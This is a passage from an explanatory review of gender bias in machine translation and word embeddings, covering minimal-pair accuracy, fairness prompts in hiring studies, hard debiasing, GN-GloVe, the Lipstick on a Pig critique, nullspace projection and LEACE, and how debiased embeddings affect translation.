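Gete and Etchegoyhen suspected that the context had strengthened the association with politics, where the training data favours men. To test this, they gave the system the same parliamentary sentences with context from TED talks. The masculine share fell back to 88%, so the subject of the context seems to matter more than the presence of extra text. The sample is small, though. Every percentage is a multiple of two, as it would be with 50 sentences. In that case, the rise from 90% to 98% would be four sentences.

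This result is a problem for ordinary documents, because the preceding sentence usually doesn't contain a pronoun that shows the person's gender. Adding context helps more when it often contains a gender cue, and does more harm when the subject is strongly associated with one gender.

### Whether models use the cue

A system that always makes librarians women will be right whenever a librarian is "she", even if it ignores the pronoun. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced minimal-pair accuracy to deal with this. It takes pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and a pair counts only if both translations are right:

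Minimal-pair accuracy = pairs with both genders right / all pairs

When translating a pair of sentences about a librarian into Italian, all three models in the study wrote "la bibliotecaria" with "she" and "il bibliotecario" with "he", so the pair counts as correct. In a similar pair about a mechanic, none of them produced the feminine "la meccanica" with "she". If a model writes "il meccanico" both times, it gets three of the four sentences right, so its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but its minimal-pair accuracy is 50%. A system that always used the masculine, or always followed the stereotype, would have a minimal-pair accuracy of zero.

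In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna and colleagues added a measure of what a model does without a cue. They replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and counted the translations in which a program could detect a gender:

Prior bias = masculine translations / (masculine + feminine translations)

If a model made the mechanic masculine and the librarian feminine in these neutral sentences, its prior bias over the two would be 50%. An even split can therefore conceal strong stereotypes, and the measure works best alongside minimal-pair accuracy. These are the English-Italian results in percent:

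| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Minimal-pair accuracy | Correct pairs that involve a stereotypically female job | Prior bias (masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 | 82.3 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 30.2 | 69.1 | – |
| mBART | 60.9 | 38.5 | 61.9 | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 13.1 | 73.4 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 | 50.4 | 75.2 |

The top three are encoder-decoder models. The others are decoder-only language models with seven billion parameters. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on ordinary and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase fine-tuned on translation instructions. The larger language models did no better than the older encoder-decoder models. On minimal pairs, TowerInstruct scored slightly below mBART and not far above a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200.

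Instruction tuning helped with gender, but the extra translation data in TowerBase didn't. Tuning tripled minimal-pair accuracy and lowered the prior bias by ten points. After tuning, the correct pairs were also split almost evenly between stereotypically male and female jobs, whereas the other models mostly succeeded with female ones. But accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%.

Stereotypes remained about as strong as before. TowerInstruct got the gender right in 75.9% of stereotypical sentences and 49.7% of anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 26 points, compared with 25 for Llama 2. Together with its minimal-pair accuracy, these figures imply that it got only the stereotypical sentence right in 39% of pairs. In 13%, it got only the anti-stereotypical one right, as when it made a housekeeper masculine with both pronouns. In another 11%, both sentences were wrong or the program couldn't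 detect a gender.

These results cover one language pair and language models built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Neither the low scores nor the fall in prior bias held for the newer TowerPlus, which followed the pronoun far more often in Spanish but had a stronger masculine default than the model it came from.

### What the attention weights add

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights. When a model updates the vector of one word piece, each attention head assigns a weight to every piece it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. A high weight on "she" means that the head takes much of its information from that word. The 2025 sentences had about 13 words on average, so an even spread would give each word about 0.08.

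In the encoder-decoder models, Manna and colleagues measured the attention weight from the profession word to the pronoun, using only pairs that the model had translated correctly. OPUS-MT had a single prominent attention head in an early layer, while NLLB-200 and mBART, which translated more pairs correctly, had at least two in deeper layers. Feminine pronouns tended to produce strong weights in a few heads, and masculine pronouns weaker weights across many. This would fit a model that uses the masculine unless it has evidence for the feminine. But most of the correctly translated pairs involved stereotypically female jobs, so the pattern may partly reflect that feminine pronouns appeared mainly where they matched the stereotype.

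The language models had a similar pattern. In one head, the weight on the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. It stayed at 0.04 or below when the model was translating the reference to the other person in the sentence, so the head wasn't responding to just any pronoun. Yet most of the increase came with TowerBase, whose translations were no better than Llama 2's. Manna and colleagues suggest that the further training taught the model to pick up the cue and that instruction tuning taught it to act on it. Attention weights alone can't establish this, because they show where a head draws information from, not what the model does with it. Their later experiment provides stronger evidence, because switching off heads changed the translations.

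### Asking a model to be fair

Users of language models can also add an instruction to be fair. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this in hiring rather than translation. They gave seven models 120 real, anonymised CVs under different names, which were either typically male or female, or gender-neutral and accompanied by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The models rated each candidate's qualifications, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary.

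With the ordinary prompt, most models favoured women in hiring and rated them as more qualified, but most also offered them less money. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was under three cents per dollar.

The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to give reasons. In the other, they reminded it that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to judge everyone fairly and without bias. Neither change reduced bias consistently across models and questions, even when the two were combined. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

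The study's bias measure makes these comparisons less reliable than they look. Its score is 1 − p, averaged over pairs of genders, where p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the answers differ by gender. Gerszberg and colleagues expect an unbiased model to have a p-value of 1, and so a score of 0. But if gender made no difference, p would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score would be about 0.5. When two prompts are both nearly free of bias, the difference between their scores is therefore largely due to chance.

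Some of the changes are far too large for that explanation. GPT-3.5's hiring decisions for candidates with neutral names didn't differ significantly by pronoun under the ordinary prompt (p = 0.26), but they did when the prompt included the fairness instruction (p of about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁷), even though the instruction gave no information about the candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. Under one of the changed prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

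The results come from a 2024 thesis and from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Other research is more favourable to prompting. Gerszberg and colleagues cite work in which asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced gender bias, and work on "moral self-correction" that linked the success of such requests to a model's size and how much training it had on human feedback.

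## Removing gender from word embeddings

Unlike gender tags and added context, debiasing word embeddings takes information away from a translation system. It can work only if it removes gender from the vectors, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Most of this research uses word2vec and GloVe, two older kinds of embedding that give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Both learn the vectors from how often words occur near each other. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

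cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals u · v.

### Finding a gender direction

Differences between word vectors often carry meaning. "King" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to…" by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this on a word2vec embedding trained on Google News and got "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…".

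They then looked for a single direction that represents gender. They used ten word pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, because one pair is unreliable when words have several uses ("man" can also be an exclamation or a verb). They calculated the difference within each pair and took the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction that best accounts for them. This component, a vector g of length 1, explained most of the variation, which wouldn't happen with ten random vectors.

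The product w · g measures how far a word leans towards one gender. When the researchers ranked occupations between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. The occupations' positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each one is (0.51), and more strongly with their positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages (0.81), so the pattern isn't limited to news articles or to word2vec.

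### Measuring the bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding as the average overlap between neutral words and the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

N is the set of words that ought to be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its overlap, and at c = 0, any overlap counts in full. For 327 occupations, with c = 1, the direct bias was 0.08. A random vector with 300 coordinates, as in this embedding, has an average overlap of about 0.046 with any given direction, so the result is less dramatic than the homemaker example suggests. The 0.08 is an average, and the overlap differs greatly between occupations.

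The other common measure is the word embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female names. Each target word gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

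s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

A positive d would mean that career words are closer to male names than family words are. To check whether this could be chance, a program repeatedly divides the target words into two sets of equal size and counts how often the difference is larger than the original. Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors from web text and reproduced a range of known human biases. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) applies the test to the language model BERT, whose vectors depend on context, by giving the model each word on its own and averaging the effect size over its layers.

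The test can exaggerate bias, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. The cosine divides by the length of each vector, and in these embeddings a vector's length depends on how often its word appears. A word that is equally associated with both attribute words can therefore seem closer to one of them just because one is rarer than the other. This matters little for "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but it could matter for "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

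They also show that the choice of attribute words can decide the result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, both times. This example is somewhat unfair to the test, though, because with one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2 and there are only two ways to divide the words. The flaw is much less serious in the test of career and family words, which has eight words in each set.

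### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main method, hard debiasing, has three steps. All vectors start with length 1, and for a word vector w, w_g = (w · g)g is the part that lies along the gender direction g.

1. **Identify** the gender direction g from pairs such as he/she.
2. **Neutralise** each word that should have no gender, such as "doctor". Subtract its gender part and stretch what remains back to length 1: w becomes (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖.
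3. **Equalise** each gendered pair, such as he/she, so that its two words differ only in gender. Let μ be the average of the pair and ν = μ − μ_g its gender-free part. Each word then becomes ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖.

A made-up example with two coordinates, the first of them gender, shows why the last step is necessary:

| Stage | doctor | he | she | Similarity of doctor to he | Similarity of doctor to she |
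|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.714, 0.7) | (−0.714, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neutralising sets the first coordinate of "doctor" to 0, but the word is then closer to "she" than to "he", because "she" has the larger second coordinate. Equalising the pair corrects this. It averages "he" and "she" to get (0.1, 0.7), then drops the gender part to get ν = (0, 0.7). Both words take 0.7 as their second coordinate, and their first coordinates become √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.714 and −0.714, which restores their length to 1. Every neutralised word is now equally similar to "he" and "she".

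Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to generate the 150 best she/he analogies from the Google News embedding, and crowd workers judged them. Debiasing reduced the share that most workers considered stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The embedding had completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", but after debiasing it gave "physician". Appropriate analogies, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer, remained. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

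Equalising can also remove distinctions that have nothing to do with bias. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but don't "grandmother" one, and a language model should know the difference. The researchers therefore also offer soft debiasing, which applies one linear transformation T to the whole vocabulary and looks for the T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, the second penalises any remaining gender in neutral words, and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.2, soft debiasing removed less of the bias than hard debiasing did.

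### Confining gender to one coordinate

Hard debiasing corrects word vectors after they have been trained. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) instead changed how GloVe is trained, so that gender information collects in one reserved coordinate. Users can keep this coordinate for tasks where gender matters, as it may in medicine, and drop it for other tasks.

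Their version, GN-GloVe, splits each vector w into a neutral part w⁽ᵃ⁾ and a single gender coordinate w⁽ᵍ⁾. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

The first is the ordinary GloVe loss:

J_G = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, and w̃ⱼ is a second vector that represents j as a neighbour. The b terms are learned adjustments for each word, and f limits the influence of very frequent pairs. Minimising this term makes the vectors reflect which words occur together.

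The next term pushes male and female words apart in the reserved coordinate:

J_D = −|Σ w⁽ᵍ⁾ over male words − Σ w⁽ᵍ⁾ over female words|

The minus sign makes the loss smaller as the two groups move apart. The researchers keep every coordinate between −1 and 1 so the separation can't grow without limit. Another version of J_D pulls male words towards 1 and female words towards −1.

The last term keeps gender out of the other coordinates of neutral words:

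J_E = Σ (v · w⁽ᵃ⁾)² over neutral words

Here v is the average difference between the male and female words in a list of pairs. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data. The squared product is zero when a word's neutral part is perpendicular to v. Both λ weights were 0.8.

GN-GloVe removed less bias than hard debiasing, as measured by the average projection of occupations on the he/she direction. This was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at keeping legitimate gender distinctions. Given four pairs of words, it picked the one that differs by gender, such as waiter/waitress, 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GloVe and 84.1% after hard debiasing. However, 20 of the 22 correct pairs were in its training lists. On the 40 questions about the other two pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75%, GloVe 57.5%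 and hard-debiased GloVe 25%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the embeddings do in a task. They trained a program to link pronouns to people and ran it on WinoBias, one of the two English test sets behind WinoMT. These are its F1 scores:

| Embedding | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 30.2 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 70.6 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 15.7 |
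| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 62.2 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 70.0 | 53.9 | 62.0 | 16.1 |

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate both roughly halved the gap. More than a third of the reduction from hard debiasing came from worse results on stereotypical sentences, as one would expect if the program had been relying on stereotypes to get them right. A gap of 16 points remained. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) notes that developers can't apply GN-GloVe to an existing embedding and have to train a new one.

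### Words that stay together

The best-known objection to both methods comes from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), whose title, *Lipstick on a Pig*, gives their verdict. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both treat a word's projection on the gender direction as its bias, and reduce that projection.
2. Removing one direction hardly changes how similar two neutral words are to each other.
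3. Words with the same stereotype were similar before debiasing, so they are still similar afterwards.
4. A program that learns from the vectors can use those similarities, and so can discriminate without any link to "he" or "she".

They conclude that debiasing mostly hides the bias. The Google News figures support the second premise. An occupation vector with the average overlap of 0.08 with the gender direction loses only 0.08², or 0.64%, of its squared length when that direction is removed, so nearly everything that determines its similarity to other neutral words remains.

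An invented example with three coordinates shows the effect. The first is the gender direction, the second represents contexts about offices and care, and the third contexts about machines:

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0.224, 0.768) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |
| mechanic | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

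After neutralising, all four words have a gender coordinate of zero, but "nurse" is still much more similar to "receptionist" (0.96, down from 0.97) than to "mechanic" (0.28, up from −0.18). If a program for screening CVs has learned from past decisions to reject receptionists for technical jobs, it will tend to reject nurses too and favour mechanics and engineers, although none of these words is closer to one pronoun than to the other.

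Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of association and called it indirect bias. They measured how much of the similarity between two words w and v comes from gender:

β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w − w_g, v − v_g)) / (w · v)

By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". But the formula measures only similarity along the gender direction. In the example above, gender's measured share of the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" would be 1.5%, even if both words appeared in the same contexts because people associate them with women.

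Gonen and Goldberg tested the published hard-debiased and GN-GloVe embeddings. They removed words that are gendered by definition, then labelled the rest male or female by which way they leaned before debiasing. For the clustering test, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender and clustered their vectors into two groups without using the labels. For the classifier test, they took the 2,500 words that leaned most towards each gender, trained a classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were labelled male and compared this with the word's original lean.

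| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier accuracy (%) | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |
| Neighbours and original lean, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours and original lean, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

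Random guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information is still recoverable. In the association test, female names were still significantly closer than male names to words for family and the arts in both debiased embeddings, although one result for hard debiasing was borderline (p = 0.047).

These tests don't show that everything left in the vectors is bias. The words in the clustering test included "breastfeeding", "bra" and even "mums" on the female side, and "training camp" and "knee surgery" on the male side. A program could separate many of them by topic, with sport in one group and clothing and family in the other, and an embedding has to keep sports words together to be useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues make a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are also related in meaning. Still, Gonen and Goldberg are right that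 a program can learn to discriminate by topic when topics are associated with gender. Their result is strongest as evidence that a zero projection doesn't prove the vectors contain no gender.

### What the mathematics guarantees

In the same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this kind of projection can work perfectly, in a certain sense. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table M, in which each entry reflects how strongly two words occur together. A word w is unbiased with respect to a pair such as man/woman if its two entries in the table are the same. If the vectors reproduce the table without error, and each word's vector as a neighbour is a fixed multiple λ of its ordinary vector, then

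M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ × w · (man − woman)

Projection makes w perpendicular to "man" minus "woman", so the right side becomes zero and the two entries become equal. The debiased vectors are then the same as if they came from a text without the bias.

The conditions are strict. The vectors must keep their original lengths, but Bolukbasi and colleagues scale them to length 1. The projection must remove every direction that the differences between the chosen pairs span, but researchers usually remove only one. Real embeddings also always reproduce the table with some error, because they compress it.

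The guarantee also covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still be biased between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference between their vectors can point in a different direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still group words by gender.

A simpler reason the two results are compatible is that the theorem concerns a word's relation to gendered words, while the objection concerns its relation to all other words. A text could mention nurses equally often with men and with women and still discuss nurses and receptionists in similar contexts. Vectors trained on that text would satisfy the theorem but might well fail the clustering test.

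Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same theory to compare word2vec vectors with the Wikipedia text they were trained on, and found that embeddings can add to stereotypes as well as copy them. On average, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were no more gendered in the vectors (0.119) than in the text (0.125), but stereotyped words were more gendered in the vectors (0.450) than in the text (0.253). "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, where negative values are female. This is probably because the model also moves words together when they share neighbours, even if they rarely occur side by side.

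### Erasing more than one direction

If gender survives outside the he/she direction, an obvious reply is to look for the other directions and remove them too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this with iterative nullspace projection, which they introduced in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the gender label of a word from its vector x. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If c is the vector of its weights, the method then replaces every x with

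x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) × c

The new vector is perpendicular to c, so the classifier computes the same total for every word and cannot tell the words apart. The researchers then train another classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds, with directions learned from data, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the ten differences from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found disappeared almost completely, and the association tests with names no longer gave significant results.

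After debiasing, a small neural network, which isn't limited to weighted sums, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear classifier of the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so the failure of one classifier doesn't prove that the information is gone. The neighbours of professions also still reflected the original bias, with a correlation of 0.734, down from 0.852. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of this correlation may be harmless, since "chemist" ought to stay near other scientific words even if they all used to lean male.

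*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and the average female vector, was about as effective as 35 rounds of projection at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender. The single projection also changed the rest of the embedding less, but the 35 rounds did better on the association test.

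*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the two groups have different average vectors. ("Better" here means a lower average error by any convex measure, which includes the usual training losses.) Averaging a weighted sum over a group gives the same result as applying the weights to the group's average vector, so if both groups have the same average, no choice of weights can separate them on average.

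The method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its formula comes to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] × δ

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Putting in either group's average gives μ, so both groups end up centred on the same point. Unlike nullspace projection, this needs no repeated training.

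The guarantee has limits. Suppose all the men are at 0 along some coordinate, half the women are at −1 and half at 1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but a program that ignores the sign could tell them apart perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear program from recovering an attribute without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Shielded Representations* (2023) makes some progress by using neural networks as the classifiers to defeat. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which still uses LEACE as its main eraser, adds that a linear score may rank people by gender to some extent even when the averages are equal.

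The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, not groups within it, and this limit can matter more in practice. The LEACE researchers erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's profession. They measured bias by comparing, for example, the share of male nurses and the share of female nurses whom the classifier correctly labelled as nurses. Across professions, the typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, the difference rose to 0.158, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared. The refitted classifier probably used differences between male and female biographies within a profession, which can remain even when the overall averages are the same.

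Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem. For the biographies, they trained each classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, to remove differences within professions too. This reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Modern language models produce new vectors at every layer, so erasing gender from the first layer's vectors may not be enough. *LEACE* describes a procedure that erases a concept from each layer's vectors before passing them to the next layer. The researchers tried it on models with up to 30 billion parameters, but they erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on), so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with gender.

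### Word lists and grammatical gender

Hard debiasing requires someone to decide which words should have a gender. "Mother" should keep it and "doctor" shouldn't, but other words are less clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "beard", since some women have beards, and "nursing", which is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding. They chose 218 gendered words by hand, with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find more among the three million entries in the embedding, which gave them 6,449 words to leave alone.

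Ethayarajh and colleagues found serious errors in the longer list, which included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". Debiasing their Wikipedia vectors with it kept only 16.5% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies, such as king/queen, but 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, the opposite of what the method should do. They then used the same projection but chose words by comparing how far each leans along a direction from pairs like man/woman with how far it leans along one from stereotyped pairs like doctor/midwife. This kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

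These figures are compatible with the fall from 19% to 6% that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported, because the two tests measure different things. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate new analogies after debiasing, so an old stereotyped analogy could still hold in the vectors without appearing among the top 150.

GN-GloVe doesn't need a classifier of this kind, but it sorts the whole vocabulary into male, female and neutral words using definitions from WordNet, an English dictionary database. Nullspace projection and LEACE also need labels. For word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues based the labels on each word's position between "he" and "she", so the labels would have missed words with stereotypes unrelated to that direction.

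Such lists are much harder to compile for languages with grammatical gender. Zhao and colleagues consider GN-GloVe suitable for any language with a list of gendered words, but Sun and colleagues think it unclear whether GN-GloVe or hard debiasing can be extended to other languages. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine, and a model needs this information to write "la mesa". A gender direction computed from "él" and "ella" might capture grammatical gender as well as the gender of people, and neutralising "mesa" could then damage the grammar without reducing bias.

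Spanish words for occupations raise a different difficulty, because "médico" and "médica" are separate words and neither is gender-neutral. Developers could equalise the pair, so that "hospital" is equally close to both words, but neutralising them would remove the gender distinction that a translation into Spanish has to make.

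## What debiased embeddings do to a translation system

A lower bias score for word embeddings helps readers of a translation only if the translation improves too. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) were among the first to test this, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. They trained an English-Spanish system on 16.6 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, the European Parliament, news and the web. Such a system normally learns its embeddings from scratch during training, but they started it with vectors already trained on the same text, using ordinary GloVe, hard-debiased GloVe or GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one coordinate. They tried each kind in the encoder, the decoder and both, which made ten versions including the normal one.

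They measured BLEU on 3,000 news sentences. For gender they used the Occupations test, which checks whether "friend" becomes "amiga" or "amigo". Besides sentences with "her", such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a refrigeration mechanic", it has versions with "him", "Mary" and "John". Every version got at least 99.9% of the men right, so only the results for women differ much:

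| Starting embeddings | Where | BLEU | "her" correct (%) | "Mary" correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| GloVe | Encoder | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| GloVe | Decoder | 30.24 | 95.0 | 4.0 |
| GloVe | Both | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased | Encoder | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Hard-debiased | Decoder | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard-debiased | Both | 29.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
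| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 29.12 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 30.13 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 30.74 | 99.6 | 56.4 |

GN-GloVe embeddings in both the encoder and decoder gave the highest BLEU score, though only 0.12 points above ordinary GloVe. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey also names this variant the best for gender accuracy, but the figures don't support that. On test sentences with the name "Mary", it was less accurate than the system without pre-trained embeddings. Hard-debiased embeddings in both the encoder and decoder had the best combined gender score.

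The results are also too erratic to attribute to debiasing. Hard debiasing raised accuracy for "her" from 2.6% to 100% in the encoder but lowered it from 95% to 12% in the decoder. These jumps probably come from the test sentences, which all begin the same way. The system chooses "amigo" or "amiga" before it reaches the occupation, so the test is nearly a single decision repeated for each job. A small difference between two training runs could therefore move a score from near 0% to near 100%, and the paper reports only one result per version.

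The normal system already got 99.8% of the sentences with "her" right, so those could hardly improve. The gains are in the sentences with "Mary", where the difficulty is recognising that the name is a woman's.

The score also doesn't cover the translation of the occupation, where one would expect a stereotype to appear. For the refrigeration mechanic, nine of the ten versions used the masculine "mecánico", most of them right after "mi amiga". Only the version with GN-GloVe on both sides produced "mecánica", and it was also the only one to produce "operadora" for a woman who operates a mine shuttle car. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that this version was better with technical occupations in general, which would be more relevant than the BLEU score, but they don't give a count. One of their sample translations also contradicts the table, because the version with a hard-debiased encoder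 used "mi amigo" for the female mechanic even though its score for "her" is 100%.

Savoldi and colleagues doubt that methods designed for English suit languages with grammatical gender. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà translated the English word lists by hand and changed pairs that didn't work in Spanish, but they didn't test whether the debiased Spanish vectors preserved the grammar. The system also kept adjusting the vectors during training, so it could have relearned the associations from the same text. They tested one sentence pattern in one language pair, which isn't enough to show whether debiased embeddings reduce bias in translation.

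### Whether embedding scores predict bias in tasks

Research on debiased embeddings assumes that less bias in the vectors means less bias in whatever uses them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this. Savoldi and colleagues describe their finding as one about translation models, but they didn't test translation. Their tasks were linking pronouns to people in English, detecting hate speech in English tweets, and detecting hate speech in Spanish tweets. The experiment had five steps:

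1. Train word2vec or fastText embeddings. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word.
2. Measure their bias with the word embedding association test.
3. Make them less biased or more biased. One method removes stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. Another moves the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together.
4. Train a system for the task on these embeddings, without letting it change them, and measure how much its precision and recall differ between groups.
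5. Repeat this for many levels of bias and calculate the correlation between the association score and the gap in the task.

The researchers found a moderate positive correlation between the association score and bias for English pronouns with word2vec, but none with fastText. They found no overall relationship for English hate speech. In Spanish, neither bias against women nor bias against migrants correlated positively with the score, except in one subset of the migrant results, which they attributed to noise.

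The researchers left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe because they expected these methods to change the association score but not the results on the task. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that words keep the same neighbours after either method. However, Zhao and colleagues found that both methods roughly halved the gap on WinoBias, which doesn't fit that expectation.

The Spanish part also shows that an English method can transfer badly. An existing Spanish version of the association test compared words for science with words for art, but nearly all the nouns on both lists were feminine, including "ciencia" and "escultura". Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

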